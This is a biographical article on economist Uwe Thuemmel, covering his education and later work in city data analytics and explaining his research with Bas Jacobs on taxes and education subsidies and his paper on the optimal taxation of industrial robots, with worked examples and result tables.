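# Uwe Thuemmel: career and research on taxation and automation

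## Education and career

Uwe Thuemmel (also spelled Thümmel) is an economist who has studied how governments should set taxes and education subsidies when technology widens the gap between high and low earners. Other economists cite him mainly for *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018), which he began as a doctoral student. In it, he worked out what tax on robots would be best for the United States and how much people would gain from it. The *Journal of the European Economic Association* published a revised version in 2023. Both versions find a theoretical reason to interfere with firms' use of robots, but very little gain from doing so. Bill Gates had made the idea of a robot tax famous in 2017, when few economists had tried to quantify it. Later work on taxing automation tends to cite Thuemmel alongside two teams that studied the question at about the same time: Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles,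 and Costinot and Werning. He has since left university research and works with data for a Swiss city.

### Studies and doctorate

Thuemmel took a BSc in economics at the University of Mannheim in Germany and an MSc in Multidisciplinary Economics at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, according to the author note in *The Taxation of Robots* (Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues, 2019), a collection of short essays from the Barcelona Economics Institute to which he contributed. He then earned an MPhil cum laude from the Tinbergen Institute's research master in 2013, according to the institute's *Placement Uwe Thuemmel* (2018).

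The Tinbergen Institute is a joint graduate school of Erasmus University Rotterdam, the University of Amsterdam and VU Amsterdam. It teaches the research master, and its fellows, who are staff of the three universities, supervise students who go on to a doctorate. A university confers the doctoral degree. Thuemmel's supervisors were Bas Jacobs at Erasmus and Björn Brügemann at VU Amsterdam.

That is why notices about him seem to disagree. A Rotterdam seminar announcement for *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2017) and the Tinbergen Institute's notice of his thesis defence, *Taxing robots?* (2019), both list him at both universities. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Taxing robots not recommended* (2019), which is almost identical to the Tinbergen notice, mentions only the Erasmus School of Economics. His doctorate is from Erasmus. *Uwe Thümmel*, a profile on The Org, a website that compiles organisation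 charts, also lists the University of Amsterdam among the places where he studied. This most likely refers to his MPhil at the Tinbergen Institute, of which the University of Amsterdam is the third partner.

Thuemmel defended his thesis, *Of Machines and Men*, on 24 January 2019. It is number 730 in the institute's research series and consists of three studies, two on taxes and education and one on robots.

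Thuemmel did some of his work on robots during a research visit to Stanford University, paid for by the C. Willems Stichting, a Dutch foundation. He acknowledges the visit in his 2018 paper but gives no dates, so it is known only to have taken place before the paper came out in October 2018. The many people he thanks for comments include Raj Chetty, Caroline Hoxby, Guido Imbens and Pete Klenow, all of whom taught at Stanford in those years. He also presented the paper at Erasmus, VU Amsterdam, Mannheim and CPB, the Dutch government's bureau for economic policy analysis.

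### The CESifo award and Zurich

In April 2018 he won the Distinguished CESifo Affiliate Award for the robot paper. He received the prize at a conference on public sector economics held by CESifo, an international network of economists based in Munich, as the Tinbergen Institute's *CESifo Award for PhD student Uwe Thuemmel* (2018) reported. Nominees must be close to finishing a doctorate or no more than five years past it, according to DICE, an institute for competition economics in Düsseldorf.

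CESifo also gives the award by field. Ulf Zölitz won the 2018 prize in the economics of education, according to the Jacobs Center's *CESifo Affiliate Award for Ulf Zölitz*, which lists the criteria as originality, policy relevance and quality of exposition. The centre is part of the University of Zurich and is not connected to Bas Jacobs.

Thuemmel described how the prize is awarded to ESB (2018), a Dutch economics magazine. Jacobs had nominated him for membership of the network, and young researchers nominated for membership compete for the prize during the conference. The judges weighed each paper's content, its presentation and its chance of being published. Rick van der Ploeg, who chaired the field, praised and mildly criticised all the candidates before naming the winner. The winning paper was published five years later.

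On 19 April 2018 the Tinbergen Institute announced that Thuemmel had accepted a postdoctoral position at the University of Zurich and expected to defend his thesis that autumn. The defence was delayed until January 2019, by which time he was already in Zurich. The October 2018 working paper lists the university's economics department as his address, and the notice of the defence lists him in its Economics of Institutions group.

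Florian Scheuer has held the chair in that subject since 2016, according to his University of Zurich curriculum vitae, *Florian Scheuer*. He studies how to design income and wealth taxes when inequality is rising, and the UBS Center's *Prof. Florian Scheuer* lists how workers sort themselves into occupations among his subjects. Thuemmel's robot paper builds on a framework by Casey Rothschild and Scheuer for taxing people who differ in several abilities and choose their line of work accordingly.

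Two senior economists, Brügemann and Jacobs, supervised Thuemmel. He and Jacobs also wrote a 2020 discussion paper on income taxes and education subsidies, which *Fiscal Policy and Human Capital in the Race Against the Machine* cites. Thuemmel used the earlier work of Scheuer, a senior colleague in Zurich, and acknowledged his advice. Thuemmel wrote the robot paper alone.

### From research to city data

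According to his profile on The Org, Thuemmel was a senior consultant at D ONE, a Swiss data consultancy, from May 2021 to May 2023, working on data engineering, data science and project management. The profile lists him as project leader for data analytics at the City of Winterthur, a municipality of about 120,000 people near Zurich, from June 2023. The months are somewhat uncertain because they come only from this profile.

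The Winterthur post is better documented. An undated event report by ZHAW, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, names Thuemmel and Fabian Bardos as the project leaders for data analytics in the city development office. Thuemmel spoke to more than 100 people from the city and the university about open government data, which public bodies collect and release for anyone to use. He said over 12,000 datasets from 141 Swiss organisations were already public. A large part of the job is preparing such data and teaching colleagues to work with it. He also announced a project, "Winterthur in Numbers", that would open the city's figures to everyone from February.

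If The Org's date is right, the city had begun to reorganise its statistics shortly before he arrived. On 5 October 2022 the city council took note of a study on the reorganisation and told the city development division to carry out the study's basic option, according to the minutes (Stadt Winterthur, 2022). Another project from the same office is a public dashboard with current data about Winterthur, to be shown on a website and at a prominent spot in the city. According to Stadt Winterthur's factsheet, *Datendashboard «Am Puls von Winti»*, the project leaders for data analytics are in charge of the dashboard. Thuemmel and Bardos hold that title, but the factsheet doesn't name anyone.

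An index entry for Thuemmel's 2023 article still lists his affiliation as the University of Zurich, but according to The Org, he had been working elsewhere for about two years when the issue appeared. The affiliation probably reflects where he did the research, so it is weak evidence that he held a university post in 2023.

### What optimal taxation asks

Thuemmel's research is in optimal taxation, the study of which taxes maximise social welfare when a government wants to redistribute but taxes change how people behave. If taxes did not change behaviour, the government could tax away every difference in income and share out the proceeds. In practice, people respond mostly to the marginal tax rate, the share of one additional unit of income that goes in tax.

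In a simple example, an engineer earns €54 an hour and an assembler earns €18. Both value the free time they give up at €10 for the tenth hour of work in a week, €20 for the twentieth, and so on. Each works until the free time lost by working another hour is worth more to them than the wage. Without taxes, the engineer works 54 hours a week and the assembler works 18.

Now the government taxes all earnings at 50% and pays the revenue back in two equal shares. This is a linear tax because everyone faces the same marginal rate. The engineer keeps €27 of each hour's pay and stops at 27 hours, while the assembler keeps €9 and stops at 9. Their incomes after tax and transfer are much closer together, as intended. But the engineer's fortieth hour would produce €54 and use up free time worth €40, for a net gain of €14. The engineer would keep only €27 of the pay, so doesn't work that hour, and the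 gain is lost. Economists call this kind of loss a distortion. It results from the marginal rate rather than the size of the tax bill, which is only about 22% of the engineer's earnings after subtracting the transfer.

A policy can also narrow the gap between the two incomes by changing the wages themselves. Suppose it moves them to €44 for the engineer and €28 for the assembler. This narrowing of wage gaps between different groups of workers is called wage compression. A tax of 25% is then enough to leave the same gap in final incomes.

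| | No tax | 50% tax, old wages | 25% tax, compressed wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: hourly wage | €54 | €54 | €44 |
| Engineer: hours a week | 54 | 27 | 33 |
| Engineer: final income | €2,916 | €1,134 | €1,344 |
| Assembler: hourly wage | €18 | €18 | €28 |
| Assembler: hours a week | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| Assembler: final income | €324 | €486 | €696 |
| Gap in final incomes | €2,592 | €648 | €648 |

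Both workers have €210 a week more than under the 50% tax, but they also work more. The engineer works six more hours and values the lost free time at between €27 and €33 an hour, or €180 in all. The assembler works twelve more hours and values the lost free time at between €9 and €21 an hour, which also comes to €180. So each is €30 better off, and the gap between them is no wider. Real people change their hours far less than these two, so the example exaggerates both the damage from the tax and the benefit of lowering it.

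The government can use a non-linear income tax, in which the marginal rate varies with income, and Thuemmel's robot paper allows for this. Such a tax is limited, however, because the tax office sees what people earn but not what they could earn. As Daubanes and Yanni explain in the collection by Durán-Cabré and colleagues, a tax that falls heavily on high incomes encourages skilled workers to work less, so that their incomes fall closer to those of less skilled workers. Compressing wages weakens this incentive. The engineer could match the assembler's income in a third of the assembler's time at the old wages but needs nearly two thirds at the new ones, and so gains less free time by settling for a low income.

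The best tax rate depends on how unequal incomes are and how strongly people respond to tax. Greater inequality can favour a higher rate, while a stronger response favours a lower one. According to work by Scheuer that the UBS Center summarises, both increase at the top when technology lets a few "superstars" earn enormous sums. The rise in inequality therefore does not automatically justify higher top rates, because top earnings have also become more sensitive to tax.

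The example also assumes that a worker's hourly wage equals what an hour of their work adds to output. In the UBS Center's *Redesigning tax systems for fairness and growth* (2025), Scheuer recalls that the 2008 financial crisis made him doubt this for some very highly paid people, and that existing models of optimal taxation did not fully capture the problem.

A government does not set wages, but it can influence them by changing what firms want to buy. In his essay for the Barcelona collection, Thuemmel explains how this works with robots. If a tax makes robots more expensive, firms use fewer of them and hire more people, above all for routine work, which follows set procedures and can be taken over by machines. Pay for routine work then rises relative to other pay. Economists call this kind of indirect result, which comes through wages and prices, a general-equilibrium effect. However,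 firms that hold back from using useful machines produce less. In the example, the two workers together gain €60 a week from compressed wages. If the policy that compresses wages reduces output by more than that, the 50% income tax is the better choice.

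## Research with Bas Jacobs on taxes, education and technical change

In two of the three studies in his thesis, Thuemmel and his supervisor Bas Jacobs asked how a government that dislikes inequality should change its taxes and education subsidies in response to skill-biased technical change. This is technical progress that raises demand for highly educated workers relative to others. In the United States, the skill premium, the gap in hourly pay between graduates and other workers, rose from 47% in 1980 to 83% in 2016, even though graduates' share of the workforce grew from 24% to 47%.

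Jan Tinbergen, the Dutch Nobel laureate after whom the Tinbergen Institute is named, described the problem in 1975 as a race between education and technology. Technology raises the demand for graduates, education raises the supply, and the skill premium goes up when demand grows faster. He therefore wanted governments to invest more in education. Additional graduates would hold down graduate pay, while people without degrees would become scarcer and earn more. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz later revived the metaphor and recommended both a more progressive tax system and more financial aid for American students.

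An education subsidy does narrow the wage gap, but it goes to people who will mostly earn more than the taxpayers who help fund it, and it can draw people into courses that cost more than they are worth. Jacobs and Thuemmel built a model to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of a narrower wage gap.

### One tax rate and one subsidy

In *Optimal linear income taxes and education subsidies under skill-biased technical change*, Jacobs and Thuemmel (2022) consider a government with few policy tools. The article appeared online in 2022 and in an issue of *International Tax and Public Finance* in 2023.

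People in the model differ only in ability. They choose how many hours to work and whether to get a degree, which takes money and effort. Abler people gain more from a degree, so only those above a certain level of ability get one. The marginal graduate is the person exactly at that cut-off, who would be equally well off with or without a degree.

Firms employ graduates and non-graduates, who are imperfect substitutes. A firm can replace some engineers with technicians, but each further replacement works less well. Wages therefore depend on how many people there are of each kind. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can swap one for the other. Jacobs and Thuemmel assume that it is above 1, so technology that makes graduates more productive also raises their pay relative to that of non-graduates.

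The government taxes all earnings at one rate, t, gives everyone the same cash transfer and pays a share, s, of the cost of studying. It cannot observe ability or tax graduates at a different rate.

An income tax on its own discourages study, because it takes part of a graduate's higher pay but gives no deduction for tuition. Suppose a degree costs €20,000 and adds €25,000 to a person's earnings. With a 30% tax and no subsidy, the graduate keeps only €17,500 of the gain and would do better not to study. A subsidy can correct this, but it can also go too far. If the state pays half the cost, even a degree that adds only €15,000 attracts students: they pay €10,000 and keep €10,500. The state spends €10,000 on such a student and gets back €4,500 in tax, a net subsidy of €5,500, on a degree that costs more than it adds. (The example ignores changes in working hours, which the model includes.)

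### The conditions for the best policy

Each policy is at its best level when a small increase would do as much harm as good. In shortened notation, the article's two conditions are:

Income tax: ε × t/(1 − t) + E = ξ − G

Education subsidy: ρ × E = L − ρ × G

In the first condition, ε is the percentage by which people change their hours when their after-tax wage changes by 1%, so the first term is the harm the tax does by discouraging work. ξ is the direct distributional benefit of the tax, which is larger when incomes are more unequal and when the government cares more about people with low incomes. L is the direct distributional loss from the subsidy, which favours graduates.

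G is the general-equilibrium effect on wages. It is the product of two terms: how much more the government values a euro earned by non-graduates than one earned by graduates, and how strongly relative wages respond to policy. G counts against the income tax because a higher tax discourages study, which makes graduates scarcer and widens the pre-tax pay gap. It counts in favour of the subsidy for the reason Tinbergen gave.

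The distortion of education, E, depends on the net tax on the marginal graduate's degree (the extra income tax that person pays minus the subsidy), on how many people are close to the cut-off and on how readily they change their decision about studying. Too few people study when E is positive, and too many when it is negative. The factor ρ = s/((1 − s)(1 + ε)) converts the effects of the tax into those of the subsidy.

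If policy had no effect on wages, G would be zero and E would be positive. The government would subsidise education but leave a net tax on it, because most graduates would have studied anyway, so taxing their gain redistributes income while deterring few people from studying. The government should give education a net subsidy, and accept that too many people study, only if the wage effect outweighs the direct loss of redistribution.

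### Why theory does not settle the direction

In this model, technical change increases inequality but does not necessarily strengthen the case for redistribution, because it also raises the wages of non-graduates, who work alongside more productive graduates. In the article's online appendix, Jacobs and Thuemmel (2022) point out that a given gain lowers a poor person's priority more than a rich person's. ξ can therefore rise or fall, since incomes grow further apart while the poorest become less needy.

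The wage effect is just as uncertain. When technology makes degrees more valuable, the most able non-graduates become graduates. They were the best-paid non-graduates and become the worst-paid graduates, so average ability falls in both groups. The government therefore becomes more concerned about both groups, but the difference in its concern for them may grow or shrink.

Technical change increases the extra tax that a new graduate pays, which raises the net tax on a degree. The new marginal graduate is also less able and costs more to educate, so the state pays a larger subsidy, which lowers the net tax. The number of people near the cut-off can rise or fall, depending on how ability is distributed. None of these effects has a fixed sign, so Jacobs and Thuemmel used data to find out which are largest.

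### Results for the United States

Jacobs and Thuemmel fitted the model to the American labour market of 1980 and 2016, then computed how the best tax and education policy changed as technology shifted in favour of graduates. They set the elasticity of labour supply at 0.3 and the elasticity of substitution between graduate and non-graduate workers at 2.9.

| | Actual, 1980 | Optimal, 1980 | Actual, 2016 | Optimal, 2016 |
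|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal income tax rate | 34.1% | about 21% | 27.5% | about 31% |
| Share of study costs subsidised | 47% | about 68% | 35% | about 49% |

The optimal cash transfer rises from about 4% to 20% of average earnings, so the tax system becomes more progressive. This agrees with Goldin and Katz. The optimal subsidy falls, which contradicts both them and Tinbergen.

The optimal subsidy fell but was still above the actual one in 2016, so the fall does not mean that the United States was spending too much on students. The levels in the table are less reliable than the changes because they depend on how strongly the government dislikes inequality, and Jacobs and Thuemmel chose a value for this that gives tax rates in a realistic range.

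The wage effect matters little for the income tax. At the 1980 optimum, the terms in the tax condition are ξ = 0.0807, G = 0.0062 (the wage effect) and E = −0.0053, which give a tax rate of 21%. With G set to zero and the other terms unchanged, the rate would be about 22%. As technology advances, the direct benefit of redistribution grows by more than the wage effect does. The tax also comes to deter some of the excess study that the subsidy encourages.

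In 1980, the subsidy's wage effect is about seven times its direct distributional loss, so the best policy is a net subsidy on education, worth about 10% of average earnings for the marginal graduate. Tinbergen's reasoning therefore justifies subsidising education beyond the efficient level, but it fails as a guide to how the subsidy should change. When skill bias rises and policy stays the same, the wage effect grows by about a third, while the distortion from excess study nearly doubles. The best net subsidy falls to about 7% of average earnings. Jacobs and Thuemmel attribute this fall to both growing distributional losses and the distortion, but by their figures the distortion accounts for most of it.

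The directions of the results do not change when Jacobs and Thuemmel vary the government's dislike of inequality, the response of working hours and the response of enrolment. Their robustness checks do not vary σ, on which Tinbergen's argument depends heavily. Katz and Kevin Murphy had estimated it at 1.41 for 1963 to 1987, while Daron Acemoglu and David Autor argued that 2.9 fits better when the data extend to 2008. If graduates are harder to replace than the article assumes, their number affects wages more, which strengthens the case for subsidies. It is unclear whether the optimal subsidy would still fall in that case.

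The model's simplified labour market also exaggerates the skill premium. Its worst-paid graduate earns a higher wage than its best-paid non-graduate, and the premium is 61% in 1980 and 97% in 2016. The model also leaves out students who cannot borrow enough to study. If rising inequality makes that problem worse, earlier work by Jacobs suggests that taxes and education subsidies should both be higher. That would support the result on taxes but count against the one on subsidies.

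### Taxes that depend on education

In the companion study, *Optimal Taxation of Income and Human Capital and Skill-Biased Technical Change* (Jacobs and Thuemmel, 2018), the government can set a more flexible income tax, which is non-linear and can differ between graduates and non-graduates. The wage effect then disappears from the conditions for the best policy.

This is because the government can now redistribute money from graduates to everyone else more efficiently, with a tax aimed at graduates. Narrowing the wage gap discourages graduates from working just as much as a tax that takes the same amount from them, but it also requires drawing more people into higher education than would otherwise be worthwhile. The best policy here always leaves a net tax on education, whereas in the linear model a net subsidy can be optimal.

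Optimal marginal tax rates follow James Mirrlees's 1971 formula for an economy with fixed wages and no choice of education. They depend on how strongly people respond to tax, how ability is distributed and how much the government values income for people at each level. Technology affects only the last of these. In simulations for the United States, marginal rates rise most around the marginal graduate and fall towards the top. A higher marginal rate in the middle collects more from everyone above that point, so it shifts money from graduates to non-graduates. Average tax rates fall for non-graduates and rise slightly for graduates, which makes the system more progressive. This result comes first in Thümmel's *Propositions to accompany the Thesis “Of Machines and Men”*, a list of short claims submitted with his dissertation.

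The net tax on education falls by more than half, from 17.1 to 6.5 in the model's units. Since marginal tax rates around the cut-off rise at the same time, the subsidy must also rise for the net tax to fall. This result still supports Tinbergen's recommendation, but for a different reason. Higher taxes discourage study, and a larger subsidy partly offsets that effect, as Erasmus University Rotterdam explained in its notice of Thuemmel's thesis defence.

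The two papers differ in whether the tax can depend on education, not simply in whether it is linear or non-linear, as their titles suggest. Two linear taxes, one for graduates and one for everyone else, would also remove the reason to compress wages. In an earlier version of the linear study, *Optimal Linear Income Taxation and Education Subsidies under Skill-Biased Technical Change* (2020), Jacobs and Thuemmel wrote that the opposite result for subsidies depends entirely on this difference.

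They prove this for the net tax, which is always positive when taxes can depend on education. The finding that the subsidy rises in one study and falls in the other comes from simulations, which also differ in other ways. The 2018 baseline sets σ at 10,000, which makes graduates and non-graduates almost perfect substitutes. With a lower value, the simulated skill premium could fall as less able people took degrees, contrary to what happened in the United States. The 2018 paper reports the same pattern for other values of σ, so the explanation is plausible.

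The two findings are also more similar than they seem, because in both models technical change makes distorting the choice of education more harmful, and the best policy reduces the distortion. The government does this by reducing an initial net subsidy in the linear model and an initial net tax in the other.

Jacobs and Thuemmel changed their view of whether a government can realistically tax by education. In 2018 they called it a mild assumption that it can, since it can observe who has a degree, but in the later article they called it realistic to assume that it cannot. Such a tax is unusually easy to run in the 2018 model because every graduate earns more than every non-graduate, so a single tax schedule and a fixed grant for graduates are enough. In reality, the two groups' incomes overlap, and the government would need a separate schedule for each.

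### When technology responds to taxes

Both studies treat technical change as coming from outside the economy. But firms choose which technologies to develop and buy, and their choices may depend on which workers are plentiful. Jonas Loebbing (also spelled Löbbing), an economist at LMU Munich, adds this response by firms in *Redistributive Income Taxation with Directed Technical Change* (2023).

In Loebbing's model, a tax reform that lowers marginal rates on low incomes and raises them on high incomes leads less skilled people to work more relative to skilled people. Firms then have more reason to invest in technology that makes less skilled workers productive, which raises those workers' wages. The greater supply of less skilled labour also pushes their wages down if technology stays the same. Loebbing finds that the effect through technology is stronger under conditions that existing evidence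 supports.

Loebbing finds that when technology responds to taxes, optimal marginal rates are up to 17 percentage points lower for incomes below the median and up to 8 points higher for high incomes than when technology is fixed. This strengthens the case for progressive taxation. He also estimates that American tax cuts between 1970 and 2005, which favoured high earners, account for at most 9% of the rise in the ratio of high to low wages over that period.

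By Loebbing's logic, a subsidy that produces more graduates would encourage firms to develop technology for graduates, which would weaken Tinbergen's remedy. Loebbing does not study education policy, however.

Thuemmel focused on the income tax because a government can rarely identify and tax every technology that favours skilled workers. Industrial robots may be an exception, and he studied a tax on them in the rest of his thesis.

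## The robot tax paper and how its results changed

The earliest dated record of Thuemmel's work on robots is a seminar he gave in Rotterdam on 27 September 2017. In the abstract, he already reported that the best tax on robots is generally not zero and may be negative, and that for the United States it is "small and positive". Just under five weeks earlier, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro had published the first version of *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), a paper on the same question. Thuemmel's working paper followed in October 2018, and in it he calls theirs parallel and independent work. The Tinbergen Institute called the robot study the main chapter of his January 2019 thesis.

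A robot tax, like an education subsidy, can narrow wage differences, but it does so by changing which kinds of workers firms want to hire rather than the number of graduates.

### Three groups of workers

Thuemmel divides workers into three groups. Cognitive non-routine workers, such as managers, professionals and technicians, earn the most on average. Routine workers, such as clerks, sales staff and machine operators, are in the middle. Manual non-routine workers, who mostly provide services, earn the least. Robots can replace routine workers, but they complement the other two groups.

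A robot tax therefore narrows the wage gap at the top and widens the one at the bottom. Suppose an engineer earns €54 an hour, an assembler €18 and a cleaner €12. When robots become dearer, firms hire more assemblers instead, and the assembler's wage rises to €20. The engineer and the cleaner are less productive with fewer robots around, so their wages fall to €50 and €11. (A realistic tax would change wages far less.)

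With a smaller pay gap at the top, the engineer has less reason to cut hours and settle for an assembler's income, so taxing engineers discourages less work. But the assembler could match the cleaner's income in 67% of the cleaner's time before the robot tax and needs only 55% after it, so helping cleaners through the income tax discourages more work. If the harm at the bottom outweighs the benefit at the top, the government should subsidise robots instead.

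### The formula for the tax

In the simplest version of the model, everyone in an occupation earns the same wage and nobody can change occupation. The best robot tax then satisfies this condition, in shortened notation:

τ × q × B = e_C × I_C − e_M × I_M

The tax rate is τ, which is negative for a subsidy. A robot costs q to produce and firms use B of them, so the left side is the revenue from the tax.

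On the right, e_C is the percentage by which cognitive wages rise relative to routine wages when the number of robots grows by 1%, and e_M is the same for manual wages. They show how strongly a robot tax can influence each gap. I_C is the welfare gain from narrowing the gap at the top:

I_C = f_C × (1 − ψ_C) × h_C^(1 + 1/ε)

f_C is the share of workers in cognitive jobs, and ψ_C is the value the government places on an extra dollar for one of them, where the average for everybody is 1. h_C is the number of hours a cognitive worker would need to earn a routine worker's income, and ε again measures how strongly hours respond to after-tax wages. I_M has the same form, but with f_M × (ψ_M − 1) in front and the hours a routine worker would need to earn a manual worker's income. I_M has a minus sign in the main formula because a robot tax widens the gap at the bottom.

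A tax is more likely to be right than a subsidy when there are many cognitive workers and few manual ones, or when the government cares most about people in the middle. The rate is zero if robots affect all three groups equally. It is also zero if people never change their hours in response to tax, because the income tax then causes no distortion that compressing wages could reduce.

### Why production efficiency fails

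A robot tax violates production efficiency, the condition that taxes do not alter how firms combine labour, machines and other inputs. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government should meet this condition if it can tax every input and output at a separate rate. It can then use those taxes to redistribute and leave firms to produce as much as possible.

For the three workers, this would mean separate income taxes for engineers, assemblers and cleaners. Thuemmel shows that with such taxes the best robot tax is zero. Jacobs and Thuemmel found much the same for education: there was no longer a reason to compress wages once taxes could differ between graduates and others. But real income taxes do not depend on occupation. An engineer who works part-time and an assembler who works full-time pay the same tax if they earn the same income. A robot tax partly makes up for the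 lack of separate taxes by occupation.

Rebelo and colleagues explain that the missing tool does not by itself justify a robot tax. If workers differed only in how much they produced per hour, firms could replace any worker with any other, and relative wages would be fixed. A robot tax would then reduce output without narrowing wage gaps. The case for the tax therefore also depends on workers being imperfect substitutes, a condition that Hisahiro Naito identified in 1999.

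### Fitting the model to the United States

Three wages are too few for a realistic estimate. Some assemblers earn more than some engineers, and people can change jobs. To allow for this, Thuemmel used Rothschild and Scheuer's framework, in which each person has a separate ability in each occupation and takes the job that pays them most.

The framework makes the problem solvable by splitting it into two steps. The first step holds the number of robots and the amount of each kind of labour fixed. This determines what each ability earns, so a person's three abilities reduce to a single number, the highest wage available to them. The best income tax can then be found almost as in Mirrlees's model. The second step compares the outcomes for different amounts of robots and labour and picks the best.

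In this version, the formula for the robot tax has extra terms because people react to the change in wages. When routine pay rises, some cognitive and manual workers move into routine jobs, which pushes routine pay down again. People who stay in their jobs also adjust their hours. Both reactions undo part of the wage compression.

Thuemmel took 1993 wages and occupations from the Current Population Survey, an American household survey. Routine workers held 59% of the jobs, cognitive workers 30% and manual workers 11%. He set the elasticity of labour supply at 0.3 and chose a taste for redistribution that gives an average marginal income tax rate of about 27%, close to the actual 28%.

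Thuemmel based the effect of robots on wages on work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had compared American local labour markets with more and less exposure to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. They estimated how one more robot per thousand workers changes wages at each tenth of the wage distribution. The United States had 0.36 robots per thousand workers in 1993, so one more would have nearly quadrupled the number. Thuemmel converted these estimates into the effect of a 1% increase in robots. In his fitted model, that increase raises cognitive pay by 0.17% and manual pay by 0.15%, both relative to routine pay.

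The model matches wages and employment well but overstates how much firms respond to the price of robots. Between 1993 and 2005, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 60% and the number of robots roughly tripled, which gives an elasticity of 3.33, compared with 18.41 in the model. Robots also increase inequality more in the model than in Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, and correcting one error makes the other worse.

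Thuemmel argues that both errors make the tax look better than it is. A robot tax can reduce wage inequality only if firms react to the price of robots, and it can achieve more when robots cause more inequality. He therefore treats his estimates of the welfare gain as an upper bound. He can't do the same for the tax rate, because a strong reaction by firms favours a lower rate while greater inequality favours a higher one.

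### What the tax would be worth

The working paper gives results for two cases. The last row multiplies the gain per person by the 2016 US population of about 323 million.

| | Occupations fixed | Workers can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Best robot tax | 1.8% | 0.86% |
| Gain per person per year | $21.14 | $9.22 |
| Gain as a share of GDP | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Gain for the whole population per year | about $6.8 billion | about $3.0 billion |

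The gain is measured in consumption, not tax revenue. It is the extra consumption that would make people as well off, on average, as introducing the robot tax does, starting from the best possible income tax. Adding the robot tax then slightly raises marginal income tax rates on low and middle wages and slightly lowers them on high wages.

The evidence on whether workers switch occupations is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no sign of switching in the United States, but Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that many German workers changed occupation while staying with the same employer. Thuemmel suggests treating the case without switching as the short run and the case with switching as the medium run. If so, more than half of the gain disappears as people adjust.

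When Thuemmel defended his thesis, the Dutch engineering magazine De Ingenieur reported a tax of 3.5–4% on the purchase of a robot, with a gain of about $20 per person a year. The gain is close to the result for fixed occupations, but the rate is about twice as high. The tax base does not explain the higher rate. Thuemmel's working paper refers to a tax on the stock of robots, but the model covers a single period in which firms buy all the robots they use, so taxing the stock is the same as taxing purchases. Converting the rate to a tax on real purchases would not give 4% either, because a tax of 1.8% a year on a robot that lasts ten years could total 18% of its price.

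The thesis most likely used a newer calibration than the working paper from three months earlier. In the thesis abstract, Thümmel gives no rate and says only that the tax is positive and has a negligible effect on welfare.

### What happens when robots get cheaper

In the 2018 paper, Thuemmel also lowers the price of robots in steps, by up to 40%. As the price falls, the number of robots per thousand workers rises from below 1 to more than 50. Average pay for routine work eventually falls below what manual workers earned at the start, and routine jobs disappear if workers can switch occupations. Inequality increases, yet the best robot tax ends up close to zero. The gain from the tax first rises to about $23 per person and then almost vanishes if occupations are fixed, but it shrinks from the start if workers can switch.

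The tax rate falls partly because the number of robots grows faster than their price declines. The formula determines how much revenue the tax should raise, and as the total value of robots increases, a lower rate raises the same revenue. The benefit of compressing wages also grows at first but later declines, which reduces the revenue that the tax should raise.

The 2023 article reverses the sequence, finding that the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. The most likely reason for the change is that the new version includes other capital, which the 2018 model left out. New estimates could also have contributed, because the tax had always depended on the balance between two opposing effects, and in 2018 robots moved the two wage gaps by almost the same percentage.

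The mechanism may help explain how a subsidy turns into a tax. As long as routine workers earn clearly more than manual workers, additional robots narrow that gap, which favours a subsidy. As routine wages fall towards manual wages, this benefit shrinks, while the gap between routine and cognitive workers keeps growing. This can only be part of the explanation, because routine wages also fell in the 2018 model, where the best policy started as a tax.

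In 2018, Thuemmel calculated the welfare gain from adding a robot tax to an income tax that was already optimal. In the 2023 article, he starts from the existing tax system instead. He finds that adjusting the income tax achieves most of the possible welfare gains, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

This helps explain why earlier work had found much larger benefits from taxing machines. In 2014, Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici calculated an optimal tax of almost 40% on equipment, with large welfare gains. Their tax applies to the returns on equipment, so for a machine that earns 10% of its value a year, the tax is about 4% of that value. They also started from the existing American tax system. Thuemmel suspected in 2018 that this starting point explained part of the difference in gains, and his later result is consistent with that.

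A separate robot tax would also create practical problems that the 2018 model leaves out. Officials would have to decide which machines count as robots, and firms might move production abroad. If a separate rate brings almost no benefit, there is little reason to accept these problems. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists the article among proposals for taxing robots and groups it with several kinds of capital tax, but Thuemmel's results give little support for introducing a robot tax.

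### The other two robot tax papers

Rebelo and colleagues model only two groups of workers, routine and non-routine. A robot tax always narrows the single wage gap between them, so a subsidy is never the best way to help routine workers. Thuemmel objects that this grouping obscures the lowest-paid workers, who mostly do manual work that is hard to automate and who fall further behind routine workers when the government taxes robots.

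Thuemmel also found much lower rates than the first version of Rebelo and colleagues' paper, which had a robot tax of up to 10% with a fully flexible income tax and up to 30% with a simpler one. In their December 2020 revision, Rebelo and colleagues found rates of 5.1% for the decade from 2018, 2.2% for the next, 0.6% for the third and zero after that. They consider Thuemmel's 2018 figures broadly consistent with these. The rates are not directly comparable, though, because a robot in their model lasts exactly one decade.

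Their tax ends because people choose an occupation once, before they start work. Older routine workers can no longer retrain, so a robot tax can help them without affecting their choice. Young people still have to choose, and treating routine workers generously would discourage the young from learning other skills. The reason for the tax therefore disappears once the older workers retire. A government would find it hard to keep to this plan, because every later decade would again have routine workers who could no longer retrain, and the government would be tempted to tax robots to help them.

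Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, both at MIT, came closer to Thuemmel's 2018 rate by another method. They derived a formula that uses only a few measurable quantities rather than a model of the whole economy. These quantities include the response of wages to robots, the shares of income that go to different inputs, and marginal tax rates. With the same elasticity of labour supply as Thuemmel, they obtained a tax of 2.7%. In *Should we tax robots?*, an article from MIT's news office, Costinot told Dizikes (2022) that robot taxes should be "pretty small".

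Costinot and Werning's method requires fewer assumptions about how the economy works, but Thuemmel points out that their formula is valid only if existing policy is already optimal. The formula also cannot show what happens when robots become much cheaper, so they used a simplified model for that question. In that model, the best tax can fall even as inequality grows.

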